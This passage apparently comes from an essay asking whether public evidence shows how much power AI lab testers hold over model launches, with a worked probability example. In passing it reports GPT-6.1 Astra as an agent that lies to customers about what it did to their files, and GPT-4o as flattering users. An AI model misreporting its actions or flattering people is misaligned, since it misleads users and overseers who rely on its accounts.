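These cases became public for unusual reasons, so they aren't a fair sample of how labs treat their testers. The Times learned about Bard because two people talked to a reporter. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users noticed the flattery and complained. If an executive had overruled a finding about password-stealing software, the victims would probably never have known which model the thief used, and there would have been no outcry from users.

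Successful warnings are also hard to see. The GPT-6 Astra system card has about one sentence on the new jailbreaks that OpenAI found and worked to block before launch. Most of a red team's useful work is probably like this: a tester finds a problem, an engineer fixes it, the launch goes ahead on time, and the fix gets no news coverage.

Two labs could therefore have the same public record and treat their testers very differently. Suppose each has 40 serious findings in a year. At the first lab, 20 of them delay a launch, but the company discloses only one of the delays. At the second, only one finding delays a launch, and the company discloses it.

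A cancelled launch is also weak evidence that testers have power, because executives may have had their own reasons to cancel. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell it (Science Media Centre). That is a good reason to approve of OpenAI's decision, but the decision reveals little about its testers' power. Any sensible company would hesitate to sell an agent that lies to customers about what it has done to their files, even if its testers could only write reports.

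The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is only weak evidence that OpenAI's testers can hold a launch. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an outsider at first thought it equally likely that the testers could hold a launch and that they could only advise. If testers with a hold would have stopped GPT-6.1 in 80% of such cases, and executives with advisers would have stopped it in 60%, the cancellation should raise the outsider's estimate that the testers have a hold from 50% to only 57%. Cancelling a model over a flaw that customers enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, would be much stronger evidence. If testers with a hold would stop that model 70% of the time and executives only 10%, a cancellation should raise the estimate to about 88%.

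Commercial motives are difficult to rule out too. Jackson expected some people to claim that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 to attract attention, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public during the summer. A company preparing to sell shares might cancel a risky model to avoid a scandal or launch it to show growth, so an outsider can't infer from the planned sale which it preferred.

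A launch despite a finding doesn't prove that the testers were powerless. They may have had the authority to delay the release and chosen not to use it, or used it and been overruled by a superior with better information. The Safety Advisory Group might have been entirely satisfied with GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, or its members might have wanted another month but settled for a paragraph about limitations because they knew the chief executive could launch without them.

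Outcomes don't settle the matter either. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody knows how it would have affected customers, and Baronchelli said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. GPT-6 Astra went on sale, but the attacks that worried its testers might take months to notice and longer to trace.

OpenAI's employees may not have to wait for an accident to learn whether the Safety Advisory Group advised against launching GPT-6.1 Astra. If the group considered the model, they have a right to a summary of its recommendation. The company could publish the same information about each launch, including those where it overruled the group.
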